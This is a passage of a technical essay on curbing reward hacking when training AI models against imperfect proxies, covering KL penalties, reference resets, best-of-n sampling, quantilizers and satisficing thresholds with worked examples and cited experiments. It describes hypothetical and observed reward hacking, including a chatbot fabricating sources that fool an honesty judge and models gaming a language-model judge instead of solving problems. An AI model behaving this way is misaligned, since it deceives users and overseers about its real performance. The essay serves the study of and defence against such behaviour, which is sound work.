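where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms of the formula, solve for ln π_ref(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

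β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor e^(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimized policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the policy would collapse onto whatever scored highest. On this reading, a larger β means the developer trusts the proxy less.

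A rare response becomes more likely than a common one when its extra reward exceeds β times the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it originally was. A response that was a thousand times rarer needs an extra reward of more than 6.9β. Only the ratio r/β matters, so a β of 0.005 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

### An example with three responses

Suppose the honesty chatbot can respond to a hard question with an evasion, a frank answer or a fabricated source that the judge mistakes for candour. These responses have reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and true values of 0, 1 and −2.

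| β | Evasive | Frank | Fabricated | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 0.153 | 0.004 | 0.165 | 0.144 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.277 | 0.193 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.954 | −0.037 | 1.20 |

The true value peaks at about 0.202, when β is near 0.8 and the divergence is about 0.21 nats. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the weight of the frank answer by 2.7 and that of the fabricated one by 20, so the fabricated answer catches up quickly once its probability is no longer negligible. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would prefer the last row, where the proxy reward has more than tripled. As β approaches zero, the probability that the chatbot fabricates approaches 1, and the divergence approaches only 6.9 nats.

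### From whole responses to tokens

In the usual PPO set-up, the developer subtracts β(ln π − ln π_ref) from the reward. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ln π − ln π_ref is a sum with one term per token. If those terms average 0.01 nats over a 500-token response, they add up to 5 nats.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, scores several responses to a prompt against each other. As Lambert describes, it puts the penalty in the training loss and not in the reward. *iGRPO* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the penalty for one token as

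ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π

The penalty on each token is never negative, and its average over tokens sampled from the policy is the KL divergence. If a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the ratio ρ of old to new probability is 0.25 and the penalty is about 0.64.

The two placements have different effects. In the gradient given in *iGRPO*, each sampled token gets a push proportional to β(ρ − 1), so the downward push never exceeds β, however far the token has risen above its reference probability. Averaged over the policy's tokens, this push is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which penalises rare behaviour much less. If the three responses above were single tokens, and the reward kept its scale, this penalty with β = 1 would lead to fabrication 65% of the time and an average true value of −1.25. With the penalty in the reward, the figures are 1.7% and 0.193.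 GRPO normally rescales rewards, so the numbers would differ in practice, but a β that is safe in one set-up may not be safe in the other.

### Holding the divergence at a target

A developer can also set a divergence budget, or target KL divergence, and have a controller adjust β to meet it. After each batch, the controller measures the divergence, raising β if it is above the target and lowering β if it is below. In the example, a target of 0.21 nats would bring β to about 0.8. Doubling the scale of the judge's ratings would then make the controller raise β to 1.6, leaving the policy unchanged. With β fixed at 0.8, the same doubling would lower the average true value to −0.62.

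The disadvantage is that the controller uses the whole budget whether or not that much movement is justified. When the ratings barely differ between responses, a fixed β leaves the policy close to the reference, while a controller keeps lowering β until those small differences, which may be mostly error, have moved the policy as far as the target allows. If the error is heavy-tailed, the policy can also meet the target without any gain in true value, as in the experiment where Kwa and colleagues held the divergence near 0.5 nats. The number of comparisons behind the proxy limits how large a budget is worth setting, but in practice developers choose the budget or β by testing several values on a held-out measure.

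Some penalties measure distance from a policy other than the trusted one. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) describes the adaptive penalty in PPO, which discourages large deviations from the previous policy. This limits the size of each step but does not limit the total distance from the trusted policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a fixed penalty of this type, with β = 0.04, in experiments that train small models from scratch. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training.

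### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with several penalty strengths, with 1.2 billion parameters each in the policy and the proxy. At any given KL divergence, a penalty gave a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score. The higher proxy score is expected in theory, because π* has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence and a penalized run moves closer to it. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, so they compared its effect to early stopping. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

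In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether an unpenalized model stopped at a certain KL divergence was equivalent to a penalized model that had converged to the same divergence. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, replied that they had only observed that the gold score curves overlap, and that he had no data on how far apart the two models were. Another reader pointed out that the proxy scores differed, so the two methods must have learned different policies that happened to get equal gold scores. The same reader expected the equivalence to fail for a proxy close to the gold model, because a policy that gets more proxy reward per nat of KL would then get more gold reward too. Gao guessed that penalized runs, which take many more steps to reach the same divergence, use the extra steps to exploit the proxy further. He added that some hyperparameters had not produced the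 effect, though it had also appeared in other environments.

Later experiments gave different results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Policies optimized against small judges that scored without reasoning showed the familiar decline in gold score. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty by default because they had not seen one improve performance.

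Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that adding a penalty to early stopping clearly helped. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on general instructions and measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers. They stopped each run early based on its win rate. The models won 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a tuned penalty. If early stopping could achieve everything a penalty can, the two sets of results should have been about equal. But Ackermann and colleagues did not compare the runs at equal KL divergence, so this is only indirect evidence against Gao's result. Whether a penalty adds anything to early stopping probably depends on the set-up.

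### Budgets that suit one model and not another

Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same divergence, which might suggest that a budget can carry over from a small model to a larger one, but Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found otherwise in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, some with a KL penalty and others with a bonus for varied output and no reference policy.

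In the runs without a reference policy, the smallest and largest models could diverge steadily without collapsing immediately, while similar divergences in the 2.8-billion-parameter model came with severe overoptimization. With a KL penalty, training was stable at all three sizes, and the largest model's KL divergence stayed small. Safe budgets evidently did not change smoothly with size, but Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so some of the irregularity may be chance. Either way, a developer who moves to a new model should determine the budget again.

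The experiment also illustrates why the reference policy matters. When the trained policy drifts from it, the KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The bonus for varied output grows too, but it rewards the drift. Even with a much lower learning rate, the 2.8-billion-parameter model without a reference policy never did better than it had before reinforcement learning.

### Moving the reference during training

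A KL penalty toward a fixed reference can hold back useful change as well as harmful change. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for a long time on tasks with checkable answers. The penalty had a β of only 0.0001 but could still come to dominate the loss, and learning slowed. When validation scores fell or levelled off, the developers did a reference reset, replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer. The scores then improved again.

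Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize, resetting the reference model at fixed intervals, and used a gold reward model to judge the results. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 62.2% of comparisons with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. Two other models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, and the fourth, which already won more than 80%, did not improve.

In theory, resets should be no better than a smaller penalty. Each stage that runs to its optimum multiplies every response's probability by e^(r/β), so i stages give the same result as one stage with penalty β/i. In the three-response example, two stages at β = 1 end where one stage at β = 0.5 does, with an average true value of −0.037. Yet in the experiment no single value of β matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the many steps each stage takes after the reward has levelled off. During those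 steps the policy moves to regions where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward, and there the proxy agreed better with the gold model. They measured this improvement in agreement, but their theory of why it happens assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have.

After a reset, the penalty no longer measures divergence from the original reference, which is the model the developer trusted. These experiments do not measure this drawback for a safety proxy. The final divergence from the original also need not equal the sum of the divergences at each stage. In the example, the first stage uses 0.10 nats and the second 0.42, but the final policy is 1.20 nats from the original. A developer who uses resets should keep measuring divergence from the original model.

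### Penalties on alignment prompts only

Developers can also leave room for learning by applying the penalty only where they want nothing to change. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Selective Generalization* by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give harmful medical advice while trying to stop the misalignment from spreading to other subjects. The bad advice stood in for a behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the model's general conduct.

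Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the intended task. Penalizing the KL divergence from the initial model on the same 300 examples worked better. This and training on pairs of better and worse answers were the two best of the seven methods compared. Longer training reduced the trade-off between the task and general alignment but did not eliminate it.

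When asked why the penalty did so much better than mixing, the team explained that the initial model had not written the 300 answers, so training on them teaches it the dataset's style. The penalty instead requires the model to keep treating those answers as it did before, which makes it harder for the model to depart from its general alignment. The team also suspected that some of the preferred answers were only better than the alternatives, and not especially aligned.

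A targeted penalty may therefore help where early stopping cannot, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on reckless medical advice, although the two experiments used different models and measures. But the penalty protects only what its examples cover. In a second experiment, a small model learned arithmetic from conversations in which the user was always right, and became more likely to confirm wrong answers. Only alignment examples about the same kind of arithmetic prevented this on arithmetic questions. This model's results also varied widely between runs.

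### Why reasoning models often drop the penalty

Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have now removed the KL penalty, though nobody seems to have counted them. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, leaves it out. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without it and Kimi among those that kept it for stability.

*DAPO* describes the KL penalty as unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Its reward also comes from checking the final answer, which gives the policy much less to exploit than a learned reward model does. Ackermann and colleagues give the practical reason that a penalty slows training and may not improve performance.

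Several teams found that removing the penalty had costs:

- *APO* (2025), on models that reason about images, reports faster progress at first without the penalty, then a decline as the model forgot earlier knowledge. The penalized model kept improving and did better on general benchmarks.
- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.
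- *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the case for removal applies mostly to raw pretrained models. Its own model could already reason when training began, and a small penalty kept its outputs varied.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) recommends the penalty when training on human preferences collapses early. With a stronger reward model of 72 billion parameters, training was stable without it.

A KL penalty does not prevent collapse under every reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards based on a model's own confidence, which cause responses to shrink until they are useless. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed this collapse but did not prevent it.

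The best evidence on whether the quality of the reward matters comes from a test by Ackermann and colleagues on school mathematics problems. They trained two Qwen models, once with a rule that checked the answer and its format, and once with a small language model as judge. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracy on new problems after training:

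| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered accuracy or made no difference. With the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty learned to get high scores from the judge and almost stopped solving problems, and the penalty prevented this. A safety judge is much more like the judge than the rule, so the trend among reasoning models is a poor reason to drop the penalty when training on a safety proxy. The last row is the method Ackermann and colleagues propose. It penalizes policies whose average reward changes sharply with small changes in the weights, and does not limit the distance from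 the reference. They caution that it could favour a wrong answer if the judge rates a whole region of wrong answers highly.

### When the reference is itself an imitation

KL penalties and divergence budgets assume that the reference policy deserves trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that a language model's reference policy is only an imitation of trusted people. An imitator that is unsure what those people would do must give some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. A policy that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

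Their main theorem makes this worse for an ideal imitator, one that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. For every hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some simple event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues near-maximal reward.
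2. The twin's program is longer by only Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. No data can lower the twin's relative weight before the event happens, because the two have made identical predictions.
4. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and a policy can adopt it at a cost of at most Δ × ln 2 nats for the rest of its life.

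If Δ is 100 bits, the KL divergence is about 69 nats. An agent allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that much in about 7,000 tokens. Collecting more data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before remain common. Capping the reward, which protects against heavy-tailed errors, does not help, since the theorem already assumes a bounded reward.

When a judge rates a chatbot's single responses from 0 to 10, and the KL penalty is part of the reward with a fixed coefficient β, training can multiply a response's probability by at most e^(10/β). With β = 0.2, a response with a reference probability of 2^(−100) would stay below one in a hundred million. This protection disappears at the much smaller values of β that many recipes use, and it weakens for agents that collect reward over long periods, because their total reward keeps growing. A hard budget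 on divergence gives less protection, since a budget of 5 nats per response would allow the same behaviour in about 7% of responses.

The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and real language models are not ideal imitators. Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. They fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral, a large open model that only predicts text. The trained model exploited the fact that Mixtral does not give simple behaviour a very low probability, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They concede that the experiment does not show whether near-optimal policies are simple, as the theorem requires.

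An overconfident reference policy causes the opposite problem. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes reference policies, learned from demonstrations, whose predictions became too narrow. The KL term then grew very large, and training became unstable or stopped improving, even when the reference's average action was reasonable. Making the reference more confident therefore does not generally resolve the objection. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that the policy avoids anything the trusted people *might not* do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the method cannot be computed exactly, and the researchers had no way to test an approximation.

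## Capping selection: best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

A KL penalty affects the model's weights during training, so a developer learns what a given β does only afterward. Best-of-n sampling applies a set amount of optimization pressure without training. It generates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, and the developer can change n at any time. This takes more computing time, because every answer a user sees requires generating and scoring n drafts.

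### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Let u be an answer's percentile, meaning the share of the reference policy's answers that have a lower proxy score. An answer at percentile u wins if the other n − 1 drafts all score below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. For them, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

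KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.24 at n = 512. The formula is exact if no two answers tie. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that in general it is only an upper bound, though many papers used it as if it were always exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the gap between the formula and the true divergence grows without limit. If a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2^n, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n.

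### Finding the right n

Suppose the honesty judge ranks answers correctly except for its top-rated 5%, which are tricks with a true value of 0. Every other answer has a true value equal to its percentile. The average true value of the selected answer is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1):

| n | KL limit (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
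| 8 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.04 |

The value has a single peak, at n = 4. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this is typical. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

The theorem's claim of a single peak for any bounded true reward is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 70th proxy percentiles and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. The average is 0.21 at n = 1, 0.26 at n = 2, 0.12 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 100, so it rises, falls and then rises again. A single peak does follow if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. That is plausible for a judge that is reliable except on its highest-rated answers, but the developer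 should check it.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a calibration method, HedgeTune, which a developer runs once:

1. Collect a sample of the reference policy's answers, and score each with the proxy and with a trusted measure of the true reward.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Find the n at which a small increase would no longer raise the average true reward.

A small increase in n shifts probability from answers below the e^(−1/n) quantile (the 94th percentile at n = 16) to answers above it. Increasing n helps only while the answers gaining probability are truly better than the ones losing it.

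A developer can estimate the true reward at every n by reweighting one set of scored answers. This allows the developer to plot the whole curve without scoring more answers, which would also reveal a second change of direction. But as n grows, the weights concentrate on the few answers that the proxy scores highest. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 scored answers give an effective sample size of about 120 at n = 16 and about 30 at n = 64. A developer who suspects a late peak should use most of the expensive true-reward scores on answers that the proxy ranks near the top.

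The trusted measure is the weak point. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge or a reward model too resource-intensive for everyday use, but either may share flaws with the proxy, as any held-out measure may.

### Softer selection

Plain best-of-n always takes the top-scoring draft. Soft best-of-n instead picks among the n drafts at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is a draft's proxy score and λ is a temperature. A low temperature gives plain best-of-n, and a high one gives a nearly random draft. (Khalaf and colleagues define λ the other way up, so that a large λ means strong selection.)

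As n grows, the result approaches the policy that training with a KL penalty of β = λ would ideally produce. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for scores between 0 and 1, the remaining gap is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n nats. With 16 drafts, this bound is 0.09 nats at λ = 0.5 but 2.3 nats at λ = 0.2, so a developer who wants strong selection needs many more drafts. When selection is weak, a developer can use a small number of drafts to try out a penalty strength before training with it.

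Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ. For each prompt, it draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more draft than that number, and keeps the draft with the highest proxy score. When proxy scores are converted to percentiles, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score.

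They tested these methods on answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from n ≈ 50 upwards. This comparison overstates the soft method's advantage, because a developer using plain best-of-n could also lower n. In the example in the table above, a soft choice among very many drafts peaks at 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of plain best-of-four.

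A more realistic test used small proxies trained on preferences from a gold reward model, and selected among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, calibration found the peak for plain best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and soft best-of-n reached the peak value without the later decline. For proxies that disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection. The main benefit of soft best-of-n therefore seems to be that a developer who has already fixed a large n can still correct for it.

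### Penalizing uncertain scores

Selection can also go wrong on problems with checkable answers if a reward model chooses the answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used an open reward model to choose among up to 512 answers to each. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Like Gao and colleagues, they attribute the drop to unusual answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

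Their remedy, which they call caution, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. This needs no human labels, and scoring an answer takes about as much computing as the reward model itself. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best n and at n = 512:

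| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets but did not eliminate it. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did best. The small network was trained only on school mathematics, so it carried over to new subjects better than the reward model did. The reward model added nothing useful on those two sets, so a developer should compare the combination with the penalty alone before crediting the combination.

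The strength of the penalty also matters. On school mathematics at n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The weight was chosen by checking answers, which a developer with a safety proxy cannot do so easily. An answer that is dishonest in an ordinary way would also look typical and escape the penalty.

### Quantilizers and the bound on harm

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule whose guarantee holds however bad the proxy is, whereas calibration and uncertainty penalties both require some knowledge of the proxy's errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 1%. A developer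 could draw 1,000 answers from a trusted model and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random, whereas best-of-n would return the highest-scoring answer.

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The proof of the guarantee is short:

1. The top fraction has total probability q under D. The quantilizer picks within it in proportion to D, so Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions inside and 0 for actions outside. An action on the boundary gets only the leftover probability, which is less than D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
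2. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions.
3. By step 1, this sum is at most the sum of D(a) × c(a)/q, which is the trusted distribution's expected harm divided by q.

If one in a thousand actions from the trusted distribution is harmful and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's harm rate is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The worst case occurs when the proxy ranks every harmful action in the top 1%, where they make up a tenth of the actions there.

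The quantilizer also gets the highest average proxy score of any rule with this guarantee. A rule that assigned more than D(a)/q probability to some action a would break the guarantee if a were the only harmful action. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore stay within this limit for each action. Within these limits, the average score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get their maximum probability first, which is how the quantilizer assigns probability.

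Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. Each of the n drafts has the original probability of being any given answer, so selection can make an answer at most n times as likely. For the same cap on harm, best-of-n reaches a lower average proxy percentile than a quantilizer. For example, best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16 both limit harm to 16 times its original level, but best-of-16 reaches an average percentile of 94 and the quantilizer reaches 97.

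A KL budget protects against rare harm much less than a quantilizer does. The 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of up to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the base policy. A policy limited only by a 4.6-nat KL budget could raise the harm rate from 0.1% to about 75%, while the quantilizer could raise it to at most 10%.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof needs harm to be non-negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part can only subtract, the guarantee holds. If it can also add as much as c, gains in the lower 99% of actions can offset losses in the top 1%, so at q = 0.01 the hidden part could average zero over the trusted distribution while lowering true performance by an average of 99c in the top 1%. If it has no upper limit, the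 quantilizer has no guarantee. For the honesty judge, the bound covers the rate of lies, but not average honesty if the judge underrates many honest answers.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies, using recorded human play as the trusted distribution. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, and an agent trained on the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the fully optimized agents on the true score in all three tasks. They clearly beat simple imitation of the human players only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory had predicted the opposite, since its guarantee applied only to a pinball game, where quantilizers did worse than imitation.

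These tests are small and use an approximation of quantilizers. Carey trained networks on the best-scoring recordings, and the top 1% of the hopping data is only about 38 episodes. Imitation also did better than full optimization on a bad proxy, so the same result for quantilizers is weak evidence in their favor.

### Choosing q and the trusted distribution

Under the bound, q should be at least the trusted distribution's harm rate divided by the highest rate the developer can tolerate. If the harm rate is 0.001 and the tolerance is 0.01, q should be 0.1 or more. But the harm rate is hard to know. After a test of 400 answers with no harmful ones, the rate could still be 0.75%, in which case a 0.01-quantilizer could do harm up to 75% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 harmless answers in a row.

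Lowering q until something goes wrong is dangerous. According to *Embedded Agency*, lowering the cut-off seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until a possibly sudden failure. In the example of the judge with a worthless top 5%, the average true value peaks at 0.69 for q ≈ 0.31, then falls to 0.46 at q = 0.1 and exactly 0 at q = 0.05, although the proxy score keeps rising. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether an agent could adapt the threshold as it learns about its environment.

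A quantilizer's safety depends mostly on the trusted distribution. This distribution has to be safe on average, but not in every action, so nobody has to vet individual actions. The standard suggestion is a distribution of what people would do, but a language model trained on human text only imitates that distribution, so the objection of Cohen and colleagues to KL penalties applies here too. If the trusted distribution's harm rate is underestimated, dividing it by q gives a bound that is too low by the same factor.

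*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing offers little advantage over the trusted model itself. A 0.01-quantilizer adds less than seven bits of selection, takes about a hundred samples per choice, and is more dangerous to the same extent that it is more powerful. I think the paper is right about this trade-off but understates the value of knowing how much a given gain in the proxy multiplies the risk, which a developer usually cannot say when the gain comes from training.

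### Repeated choices

The bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at every step, the bound applies to each step separately, so the risk can accumulate. If each step has a 10% chance of harm, ten independent steps have a 65% chance of causing harm at least once, compared with 1% for ten steps sampled from the trusted distribution.

The problem is worse for plans that are harmful only as a whole. If a plan has ten steps and the trusted distribution would take each one once in a hundred times, it would carry out the whole plan with probability 10^(−20). A 0.01-quantilizer applied to each step could take every step with certainty if each one ranked highest, making the plan 100^10 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

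An agent can restore the bound by choosing once among complete plans, but it then gains much less. Suppose a task's total score is the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed step scores. Picking from the top 1% of whole plans raises the total a tenth as much as picking from the top 1% at every step, because good and bad steps largely cancel within each plan. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also finds that selecting whole sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer.

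*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer that can modify itself or build other agents has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI answers that handing decisions to a maximizer would be a bizarre action under a good trusted distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. This argument holds for one choice, but repeated choices weaken it in the same way.

### The objection that caps cost too much

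Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) do not expect quantilizers and similar agents to be worth using. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they argue that such agents restrict planning and execution uniformly, which would reduce performance significantly. The cap applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If the trusted distribution would produce a brilliant research idea once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer produces it at most once in ten thousand, and developers want advanced systems largely for such ideas. Yu and colleagues similarly found that an earlier method, which keeps the selected answers close to the original distribution, was too conservative to benefit from extra samples.

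However, whether a cap lowers performance depends on how good the proxy is. It does so only where the proxy would have stayed reliable under more optimization. Where more optimization would push performance past its peak, a cap helps. In the mathematics experiment, stopping at the best n gave almost 8 points more than going on to 512. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect proxy does worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. On that view, a capped agent should often be compared with a maximizer that has failed.

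Shah and colleagues also say that most methods for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems and that measuring the trade-off will take more experiments, so their estimate of it is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

A developer can apply the cap selectively. Yu and colleagues' penalty applies mainly to unusual answers, and Taylor proposed restricting a quantilizer's impact only within a chosen domain. An agent that writes software could search without a cap for code that passes a reliable test suite, and quantilize only when a choice depends on a judge's opinion, such as whether to ask for wider access to a company's systems.

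## Aiming for a threshold instead of a maximum

A developer who caps selection still prefers a higher proxy score to a lower one. With a threshold target, the developer decides which score is good enough and gives no credit for anything above it. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. In a 1956 article he argued that organisms with limited abilities look for options that meet their needs well enough rather than the best one. A tenant who takes the first flat with two bedrooms under a certain rent is satisficing.

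### Three procedures with a threshold

AI researchers apply the idea in three easily confused ways. Suppose the company behind the honesty chatbot treats a rating of 7 out of 10 as good enough.

- In constrained training, the company makes the chatbot as useful as possible while keeping its average honesty rating at 7 or above.
- With a capped reward, the company trains on the honesty rating but counts every rating above 7 as a 7.
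- In first-pass selection, the company leaves the weights alone. The chatbot writes drafts one at a time, and the user gets the first one rated 7 or more.

First-pass selection draws at random from the reference policy's passing answers, so it is a quantilizer whose fraction q is the pass rate. If one draft in ten passes, harmful answers become at most ten times as likely. On a hard prompt where one draft in a thousand passes, they could become a thousand times as likely. The company can restore a fixed bound by allowing only, say, 20 drafts and having the chatbot decline to answer if none passes.

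A capped reward can do much better than a KL penalty alone. Take the earlier example in which the reference policy gives an evasive answer (probability 0.9, judge's score 0, true value 0), a frank one (0.099, 1 and 1) or a fabricated source (0.001, 3 and −2). The table gives the average true value after training with a KL penalty of strength β:

| β | Full score | Score capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
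| 1 | 0.193 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | −0.037 | 0.437 |
| 0.2 | −1.99 | 0.91 |

With the cap, frank and fabricated answers earn the same reward, so frank answers stay 99 times as common at every β. Lowering β then only replaces evasive answers, and the true value approaches 0.97. First-pass selection with a threshold of 1 reaches that value directly but needs ten drafts per answer on average. Both results depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 2, only fabricated answers pass.

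### Constrained training, step by step

Write R for the chatbot's average usefulness score, S for its average safety score and s for the threshold. The company wants the largest R for which S ≥ s. The standard method, called Lagrangian relaxation, turns this into ordinary training on

R + λ × (S − s)

where λ is a weight on the safety score that is never negative. Training alternates between two steps:

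1. Update the chatbot to increase R + λS.
2. Measure S on fresh answers and change λ to λ + α × (s − S), or to zero if that would be negative.

The weight rises while the score is below the threshold, so training pushes harder on safety, and it falls once the score is above the threshold. The step size α sets how quickly the weight changes.

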